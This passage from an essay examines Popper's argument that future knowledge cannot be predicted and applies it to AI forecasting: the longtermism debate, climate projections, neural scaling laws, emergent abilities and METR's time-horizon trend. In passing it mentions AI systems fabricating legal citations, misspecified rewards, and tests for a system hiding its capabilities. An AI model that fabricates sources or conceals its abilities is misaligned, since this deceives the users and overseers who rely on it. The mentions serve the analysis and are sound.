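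Popper argued that a predicting machine cannot predict its own results. A faster machine could predict them from outside, but Popper treated the two machines together as a single predictor, which cannot predict its own results either. He extended this to any group of scientists and machines that share their findings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. The proof would also apply to a forecast by a very capable AI system, because the system would belong to the society whose knowledge it was predicting.

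The proof shows only that a predictor cannot work out its own future results in full before reaching them. It still allows rough or probabilistic forecasts of those results. For example, someone about to toss a coin can say there is a 50% chance that in a minute they will know it landed heads, which is a very modest forecast about the content of their future knowledge.

Popper said that his argument still allowed many social predictions. For example, economists can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He claimed only to have refuted the possibility of predicting history "to the extent" that new knowledge may affect its course. Read strictly, that phrase rules out forecasting almost anything about AI, because new knowledge could influence any of it. The proof supports only a looser reading, in which a forecast becomes less reliable the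 more it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues against step 2. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now. Nobody has any of it now, by definition, but this does not show that there will be any, or that nobody can foresee what later generations will accept as science. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

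This is a fair objection to Popper's short defence of step 2. It does not affect the proof about the machine, which depends on how long a calculation takes and not on a definition. But the proof is too narrow to support step 3, so Popper still needs the claim that important and unforeseen discoveries will keep coming. The Mises Wire article accepts that claim as a good bet because it has often been true. But the claim is a generalisation from history, and Popper had promised a refutation "for strictly logical reasons".

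### Masrani and Daniel

In December 2020 Vaden Masrani, a graduate student in machine learning, posted *A case against strong longtermism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Strong longtermism is the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very long-run future. Its supporters often give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Masrani cited Popper's preface as a proof that nobody can know enough about that future to plan for it.

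Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in the comments. He guessed that longtermists would agree with Popper that no social science corresponds to theoretical physics, and asked why they couldn't make do with the conditional predictions that Popper allowed. He pointed out that people who plan for climate change are in the same position. The damage by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture and the ways people find to adapt, which all depend on future knowledge, but that doesn't mean governments should do nothing.

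Another commenter objected that climate change is already happening and scientists can measure it, whereas nobody had observed human-level AI. Daniel answered that the two problems "differ in degree but not in kind". He said that nobody had observed six degrees of global warming either, and that researchers had already seen AI systems go wrong, for instance because someone had specified the wrong reward. He thought a forecaster could extend trends in both cases, for example by using Moore's law, if it continued, to estimate when a computer with the processing power of a brain would cost a given sum. He granted that there was more data on the climate.

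Daniel also thought that planners could not avoid rough estimates. A good forecast of warming in 2100 is little use to someone who has no idea what energy technology or relations between the United States and China will be like in 2050. Another reply in the thread made a similar point about chief executives and health ministers, who cannot calculate all the effects of a decision and so use simplified models. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it does not make the estimate accurate.

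Daniel's most memorable objection was that Masrani's reasoning would stop him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party the next day. He was responding to a different argument from Popper's, that there are infinitely many possible futures and so they have no well-defined probabilities. The objection doesn't refute Popper's argument, because a scientific discovery is unlikely to change how many guests come the next day.

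In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (July 2021), Masrani replied to Daniel that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts because they rest on laws rather than trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because gravity will work the same way then. Climate scientists can likewise rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a law of thermodynamics under which warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Trends, however, can stop at any time. Masrani also attributes to Daniel the claim that long-term forecasts are the only ones worth attempting, which is not in Daniel's comments on the climate. The wording closely follows Popper's description of the historicists.

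Daniel and Masrani both used *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* as warnings. Daniel thought the books showed the danger of planning only on what looks predictable, and Masrani thought they showed what happens when people treat trends as laws. Masrani's reading fits *The Population Bomb* (1968) well. Its author, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s as population outgrew food supplies. New varieties of wheat and rice prevented much of this, but plant breeders had already developed them when the book appeared, so Ehrlich could have known about them. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a poor example of prophecy, because its computer simulations predicted a collapse within a hundred years only if growth continued unchanged, and the book added that people could change course.

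### Do climate forecasts rest on laws?

Masrani's contrast describes only part of a climate forecast. Physical laws and measurements let scientists estimate how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas will cause. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the long-run warming from doubling carbon dioxide at between 2.5 and 4°C. But how much gas people will emit depends on population, energy prices, politics and inventions, and no law of physics determines it.

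The IPCC therefore projected warming for several emissions scenarios without forecasting which would come about. Its best estimates for the end of the century ran from 1.4°C above late-nineteenth-century temperatures, if emissions fell very fast, to 4.4°C, if they kept rising steeply. The three-degree difference comes from human choices and technology. These are conditional predictions, and turning one into a forecast for 2100 requires a forecast of emissions, which rests largely on trends.

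A climate model can accurately describe how the climate responds to greenhouse gases and still forecast the wrong amount of warming because the assumed emissions were wrong. In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA projected, in their middle scenario, about 50% more warming over the following three decades than actually occurred. Most of the error came from assuming too much methane and too much of the refrigerant gases that governments later restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 past projections in "Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" (2020). Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

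Masrani weakens his own contrast in an appendix on the climate. He relies on *The Signal and the Noise* by the statistician Nate Silver, and treats most climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead as close to meaningless. He still considers it secure that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that more of them will warm it further. He also quotes a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought that computer models were good at projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. If he is right, the laws support much less long-range forecasting than his comparison with AI suggests. Hausfather's results suggest that he was too pessimistic about temperature forecasts.

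Climate scientists, however, have a tested relation between the gas in the air and the temperature, which they established separately from any trend in emissions. An AI forecaster needs a similar relation between computing power and what a system can do. Daniel's example of Moore's law does not include one. If computing power keeps getting cheaper at a known rate, we can calculate when a certain amount of it will cost £1,000, but not what anyone could do with it. Masrani asked what the corresponding laws were, and the rest of Daniel's comments do not supply one either.

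The difference is still one of degree, because researchers can look for such a relation, measure how well it holds and find where it fails. Fitted scaling laws for AI models are the main attempt to do this. If they predicted useful abilities as well as they predict a model's error, AI forecasts would be closer to climate forecasts. The forecaster would still have to assume a trend in spending and chip production, as a climate forecaster assumes a trend in emissions.

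### Predicting an invention without inventing it

Masrani defends step 2 with a story from *After Virtue* by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Someone in the Stone Age predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The first person explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

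The story works because a description of a wheel is nearly enough to make one. For many inventions, a description is not enough. As Mises Wire notes, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They could say that it would show moving pictures of distant events without saying how it would work. MacIntyre restricted his conclusion to inventions that consist essentially in working out a radically new concept. A machine that can do a programmer's job is not a new concept, though the method of building it may be.

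A defender of the proof made much the same distinction in the forum debate. He argued that people can predict that physicists will one day unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, but cannot describe the theory in advance. He thereby concedes most of what a forecaster of AI capabilities needs. For example, a forecast that AI systems will be able to run a company's accounts unaided by 2030 specifies a task and a date but not a design.

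The strongest reason to expect a capability is that engineers already know a method for it and only need to make that method bigger, cheaper or more reliable. If the capability needs an idea that nobody has had, a forecaster can at best use the rate at which similar problems have been solved in the past. For example, if mathematicians solve about 2% of a certain class of open problems each year, the chance that they solve a particular one within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This estimate doesn't require knowing the solution, but it gives very little information about any one problem, and it depends on choosing the right class.

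Popper's argument often applies more strongly to forecasts of harm than to forecasts of capability, because how a system fails depends on how it works. Somebody in 1990 might well have predicted that computers would write fluent legal documents. It would have been much harder to predict that the documents would cite court cases that did not exist, as ChatGPT's did for two New York lawyers in 2023. That failure comes from training a system to produce likely text, and hardly anyone in 1990 expected programmers to build a legal assistant that way. Some risks depend less on design, since almost any system that can find weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

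### Two years and a hundred years

Popper's argument applies to forecasts of any length, but it is much weaker for short ones because new knowledge usually takes a while to have large effects. The first nuclear reactor ran four years after the discovery of fission in December 1938, even with wartime government funding. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Someone forecasting two years ahead can therefore expect most of the relevant discoveries to have been made already, even if only specialists know about them.

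A discovery made after a two-year forecast can affect the results before the two years end, and this is more likely with software than with reactors. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

If there is a constant 5% chance each year of a discovery that breaks a particular trend, the chance that the trend survives for n years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls as the forecast horizon gets longer.

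| Years ahead | Chance that the trend is still intact |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

This model has no point at which forecasting becomes impossible, which supports Daniel's view that the difference is one of degree. But a large enough difference can make a forecast worthless, which supports Masrani's practical conclusion about the distant future. The 5% rate is invented, and a real forecaster would have to estimate it from past surprises. If AI systems take over a growing share of research, the rate may rise during the forecast period, and the forecast's chances of survival would then fall faster than the table shows.

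*Predictions*, a 2009 post on the social science blog Understanding Society, reaches a similar conclusion without Popper's argument. It describes projecting stable trends into the near future as the most defensible kind of social prediction, and longer projections as more doubtful because institutions and behaviour will change in the meantime. It also notes that predicting the direction of a change, or a range of outcomes with a probability for each, is easier than predicting a single event. For example, a forecaster could correctly predict that AI will write more of the world's software in twenty years without knowing how much more.

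The most extreme figures are in a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, the main target of Masrani's essays. In one of its scenarios, digital beings spread through the Milky Way and last for 10¹¹ centuries, with 10³⁴ lives per century, or 10⁴⁵ lives in all. These figures are estimates of how many lives there could be if certain things happened. Masrani describes the multiplication as extending a trend without limit, which is not quite right, since nobody has observed digital lives increasing at any rate. But Popper's argument applies fully to the figures, because people would have to learn an enormous amount for those things to happen.

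### Technological prediction and prophecy

Popper contrasted prophecy with what he called technological prediction, which states what people must do to get a certain result. A warning that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, because it concerns an event that people cannot prevent. An engineer makes a technological prediction by saying that a shelter will withstand typhoons only if it has concrete buttresses on its north side. Builders can use this prediction even if nobody knows when the next typhoon will arrive.

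In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, Silcox places speculation about the Singularity in a "border zone" between the two. Writers on the subject treat the Singularity as a product of human ingenuity, which makes it look like an engineering project. They also treat it as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason, since people could not follow what much more intelligent machines were doing. Silcox then discusses fiction by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling and argues that imagining life among such machines calls for even more doubt than Popper had about whether people can understand their own history.

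Popper's argument applies to only part of many AI forecasts. Suppose someone predicts that engineers will build a system that can improve its own design, and that it will then transform society within a year. Other engineers can examine what building such a system would take. But the second part of the prediction depends on what the system discovers, which neither the forecaster nor the system can work out beforehand.

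The distinction also affects what people do with a forecast. Popper, who was briefly a communist in his youth, later described the trap he had fallen into: if socialism was bound to come, everyone had a duty to help it along, and anyone who resisted was to blame for the bloodshed. Masrani thinks that longtermists who expect superintelligence are in a similar trap, and that it gives them an excuse to ignore present suffering. The warning is fair for anyone who regards superintelligence as inevitable. It applies less well to people who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, because they must believe that it is avoidable. They mostly need technological predictions, such as which tests would reveal that a system is hiding its capabilities, and they can check many of these on existing systems.

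## Neural scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas for a model's error. They are the closest thing in AI to climate scientists' relation between greenhouse gases and temperature. Researchers have checked them on hundreds of models, so they deserve to be called laws more than any other regularity in AI does. They predict how well a language model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do.

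### Loss, parameters, data and computation

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss on the token that actually comes next is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50%, and 4.6 if p was 1%. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. An average loss of 1.94 is about what a model would get if it always split its probability equally among seven tokens, one of which was correct.

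The number of parameters, N, is the number of adjustable values in the network. The amount of data, D, is the number of tokens used in training. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Applying one parameter to one token takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, so C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

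### Two recipes for the same budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss follows a power law in each quantity, as long as the other two are plentiful. For model size the law was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Under a power law, doubling the number of parameters N always multiplies the loss by the same factor, here about 0.95. The exponent for compute was only 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules.

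Unlike Popper's historicists, Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws would have to fail. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss cannot fall to zero. At large enough scales, their compute law also predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed. They estimated that the two laws would cross at roughly a trillion parameters and 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Within two years, DeepMind trained a model called Gopher with about 6 × 10²³ operations, close to the predicted crossing.

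By then, the scaling advice behind the crossing was in doubt. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

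Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. The rate should fall gradually and reach its minimum as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still too high. This made training on less data look worse than it was and skewed their estimate of how size and data should grow. They had also relied mostly on much smaller models, and the relation between compute and loss bends slightly as models grow.

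DeepMind tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its data and about the same compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two. It adds that the rule applies only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text, because it costs less to run.

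This revision kept the power-law shape but changed the practical advice. For two years, developers had built models that were too large for their data, because of a training detail that Kaplan and colleagues had considered unimportant.

### A worked prediction and a corrected fit

Hoffmann and colleagues combined size and data in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

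1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

For Gopher, the size term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251, which together with the constant term of 1.69 give a total of 1.99. Gopher was therefore short of data, and making it bigger would hardly have helped.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the institute Epoch AI found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants were wrong. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods supported the ratio of 20 that Chinchilla had used.

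Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of adding them up and so stopped before reaching the best fit. The same fault produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the lead researchers on the Chinchilla work confirmed the mistake. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and they bring the best ratio back to about 20.

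The table compares the losses that the two sets of constants predict.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| Limit of unlimited size and data | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

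The published and corrected constants give similar predictions for Gopher and Chinchilla. The predictions differ more for the hypothetical model, which would take about 200 times Chinchilla's compute. Its loss would be 0.11 above the lowest possible loss with the published constants, but only 0.06 above with the corrected ones. A forecaster using the published formula would therefore have estimated that there was almost twice as much left to gain from scaling as one using the corrected formula.

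*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. According to *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), the fitted law also varies with the range of compute and the training runs a researcher includes.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

Scaling laws had their clearest success with GPT-4. OpenAI could not afford to train the model several times to find the best settings, so its engineers wanted to predict the result of a single run. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they trained much smaller models by the same methods, fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, and extended it to GPT-4's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) interprets the report to mean that none of the smaller models used more than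 a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

A factor of 10,000 is more than 13 doublings, and few extrapolations are accurate over such a large range. But OpenAI published the prediction only after it knew the outcome, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made other predictions that failed. OpenAI had also kept other things equal by designing its training methods to behave the same way at every scale.

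The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes some success in predicting abilities. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But extending earlier results would have given the wrong answer for a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can recognise that a bet was unwise even though it paid off. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

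### From loss to ability

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared this to economic growth, which can be steady without showing which technologies produce it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities also appear this way, tests on a small model give little warning that a larger one will have them.

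Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on a ten-token answer |
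|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%, the score barely changes, but at 95% accuracy it reaches 60%. Anyone who looks only at the score sees what looks like a sudden new ability, though the model has been improving steadily. When Schaeffer and his co-authors regraded arithmetic answers with a measure that gave partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks just by choosing a suitable measure.

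Not everyone accepts that this rules out emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, denies that the claimed abilities "evaporate" under a different measure. It also objects to how Schaeffer and his co-authors searched for emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100 on their scale, which the survey considers a very strict threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some jumps might be genuine. It reports abrupt changes in small models even when they are measured with continuous, internal quantities.

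Another objection is that, in practice, people often care about the strict score. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, so the jump from 11% to 60% is real for the customer. Forecasters can still use Schaeffer's argument by measuring accuracy per token in small models, extrapolating it, and then calculating the strict score. This works if accuracy per token follows a smooth curve and the mistakes are roughly independent. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps, where a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the length of task that a system can complete.

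Many abilities don't follow a smooth curve. "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks" (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results for 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably with falling loss in only 39% of them. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

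One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular ability may affect very little of that text. For example, a model could become much better at chess without noticeably changing its average loss, because chess moves make up a tiny share of what people write. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different abilities. This also limits forecasts of risk, because even a developer who knows the next model's loss precisely can't infer from it whether the model can break into a computer network.

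### More flexible formulas

Some researchers have responded by looking for better formulas. As with exponentials and S-curves, the choice of formula can greatly change long extrapolations. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys estimates of how loss falls with compute. Nearly all the studies that fitted a power law with no minimum loss got an exponent of about 0.05. Long extrapolations from this power law conflict with the corrected Chinchilla formula, even though the agreement between studies looks like strong evidence for a law. If Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 continued to fall at that rate, 200 times the compute would bring it down to about 1.51, far below 1.82, the lowest possible loss under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

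Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a much more general formula in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. It covers model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate together. It also lets the curve bend, or fall and then rise again, so it can describe a model that gets worse because it has seen the same data too many times. Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to part of their data and tested it on the rest, and it extrapolated considerably better than simpler formulas.

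The extra flexibility requires more constants. In an earlier version of the formula with only one input, each bend needs three, for where it occurs, how sharp it is and how much the slope changes. Nobody can estimate them until the bend begins to show in the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that when a stretch of the curve is flat, the model may have stopped improving or may be about to improve sharply.

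Lee and colleagues built a system that gives a range of outcomes instead of a single prediction. They assumed that when loss is falling, the current pattern will continue. They reasoned that almost anything could happen at an unexpected bend in the curve, and that allowing for one would make the ranges too wide to be useful. This is reasonable for an engineer planning next month's training run, but the ranges leave out unexpected bends, which a long-range forecaster should worry about most.

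In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, instead of choosing a formula. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, which converts loss into accuracy with an S-curve for each task, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network was also more accurate on unfamiliar families of models, where the S-curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

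These results show that part of the unpredictability came from the formulas. However, the test was easier than OpenAI's with GPT-4, because predicting a run from its first fifth means extrapolating compute by a factor of five, while OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. The largest models in the test had 12 billion parameters. The network's predictions also come with no explanation that would help anyone judge whether they will hold for a new kind of model.

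### Why loss might follow a power law

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws. Researchers have since proposed many explanations, most of them based on properties of the training data. Some facts and skills appear constantly in text, while many others appear rarely. If their frequencies follow a power law and a model learns the common ones first, each further improvement takes more training than the last, and the loss also follows a power law. On this view the exponents depend on the data, so a model trained on a different kind of data could improve faster or more slowly.

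Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from how the networks work and are the same for a wide range of data. They identify three sources of loss:

- Training is incomplete. The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities makes progress slow down as the predictions become confident, and this part of the loss falls with the cube root of training time.
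- The network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. This part is inversely proportional to the network's width.
- Successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out. This part is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

In a network with the best proportions, the loss due to limited width and depth falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of parameters. If training also uses fresh data throughout, the loss due to incomplete training falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of training data. The best use of a compute budget C increases N and D equally, each in proportion to the square root of C, so the loss above the minimum should fall as C^(−1/6).

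The Chinchilla fits are consistent with this. The exponent for size was 0.34 in the original fit and 0.35 in the corrected one, and the exponent for data was 0.28 in the original and 0.37 in the corrected one. Liu and Gore found similar agreement in two other families of models, though they left out some Chinchilla runs with very little training, which did not follow the pattern. They call their proposal a hypothesis and acknowledge that the evidence is weaker for the effects of width and depth than for the effect of training time. Another theory, based on the statistics of language, predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which matches the early part of training. Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage of training.

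Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.53 for models trained on computer code, compared with 0.50 for web text. These similar values don't show that the exponents α and β are fixed across kinds of data, because each value equals β/(α + β), which depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. Doubling both would leave it unchanged. Testing the theory requires measuring α and β separately on very different kinds of data.

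The theories also differ about what could end the improvement. If the amount of data is the main limit, improvement may slow or stop when developers run out of new text. Liu and Gore think training is limited mainly by the number of steps, so developers with a large and varied enough collection of text could make further progress by reusing it. The main fitted curves cannot settle this, because they are based on training runs that used nearly all their text only once.

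### A law with local constants

The scaling formula gives the loss a model of a certain size will reach after a certain amount of training, and anyone with enough computers can check it by training a new model. It is therefore not a trend in Popper's sense, which describes what has happened over a period. Researchers can also use the formula to estimate what would have happened under other conditions, such as what GPT-3's loss would have been with five times as much text. Moore's law gives no basis for saying how many components chips would have had if the industry had spent half as much.

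Scaling laws are not universal, because their constants depend on the network's design, the training text, the training method and how the developer divides text into tokens. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts scaling laws among the few results in deep learning that extrapolate well. He contrasts deep learning with physics, where the same law of gravity applies to objects on earth and to the moon.

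Neural scaling laws are best described as ceteris paribus laws whose constants have to be measured in each setting. Under Hooke's law, similarly, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to how far it stretches, but an engineer has to measure each spring's stiffness first. OpenAI did much the same for GPT-4 by fitting the constants to its own small models. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents are more general and only the other constants are specific to each setting.

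### From compute to a date

The formula doesn't include time, so a forecaster who wants a date must add a forecast of compute. Suppose the loss above the minimum falls with compute C as C^(−1/6). Halving it then takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute. If developers' spending on compute rises by a factor of 2.9 each year and chips give 1.4 times as much compute for the money, compute grows about fourfold a year and the halving takes three years. If spending stops growing and chips continue to improve at the same rate, the halving takes more than twelve years. The nine-year difference comes entirely from the assumption about spending, so a forecast of a date based on scaling laws is only as reliable as the trends in spending and chips.

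Better training methods complicate the forecast further. Liu and Gore mention a new method called Muon, which appears to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much. Such an improvement lets developers reach a given loss sooner and with less compute. But there is no law for how often researchers will find one, and Popper said nobody could predict this kind of future knowledge.

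New methods can also improve a model's abilities in ways that the formula does not cover. In December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that could use much more computation on each problem before answering. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. L(N, D) has no term for computation that a model uses after training, so even someone who knew the exact training loss of every model released that year could have failed to predict the advance.

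## The trend in how long a task AI can complete

Forecasters who can't work out a model's abilities from its loss can measure those abilities directly and extend the trend. The chart they use most, from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), shows each leading model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human.

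METR introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They predicted that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. In Popper's terms, which they don't use, the doubling is a trend.

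### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and use tools, then attempts each task six times.

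For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The formulas that METR (2026) gave in a technical note in March amount to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

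For example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve through these two points is quite shallow, with a β of about 0.58. On this curve, the model has a 96% chance of completing a one-minute task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 22% for a forty-hour task.

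METR then plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, using a logarithmic scale for the horizon, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, though many readers take it to be the time an AI system can work alone. One of the original paper's main authors corrected this misreading in a January note for METR (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that tracks the results, adds that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

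### One chart, several doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks. The doubling time depends on both the set of tasks and the period used for the fit.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
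| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 row hardly changes, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, the new tasks make progress look about a fifth faster, even though the models had not changed. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

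In March METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had added a penalty to the fit that inflated the 50% horizons of recent models (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut those horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Such a penalty typically flattens the curve, and when a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

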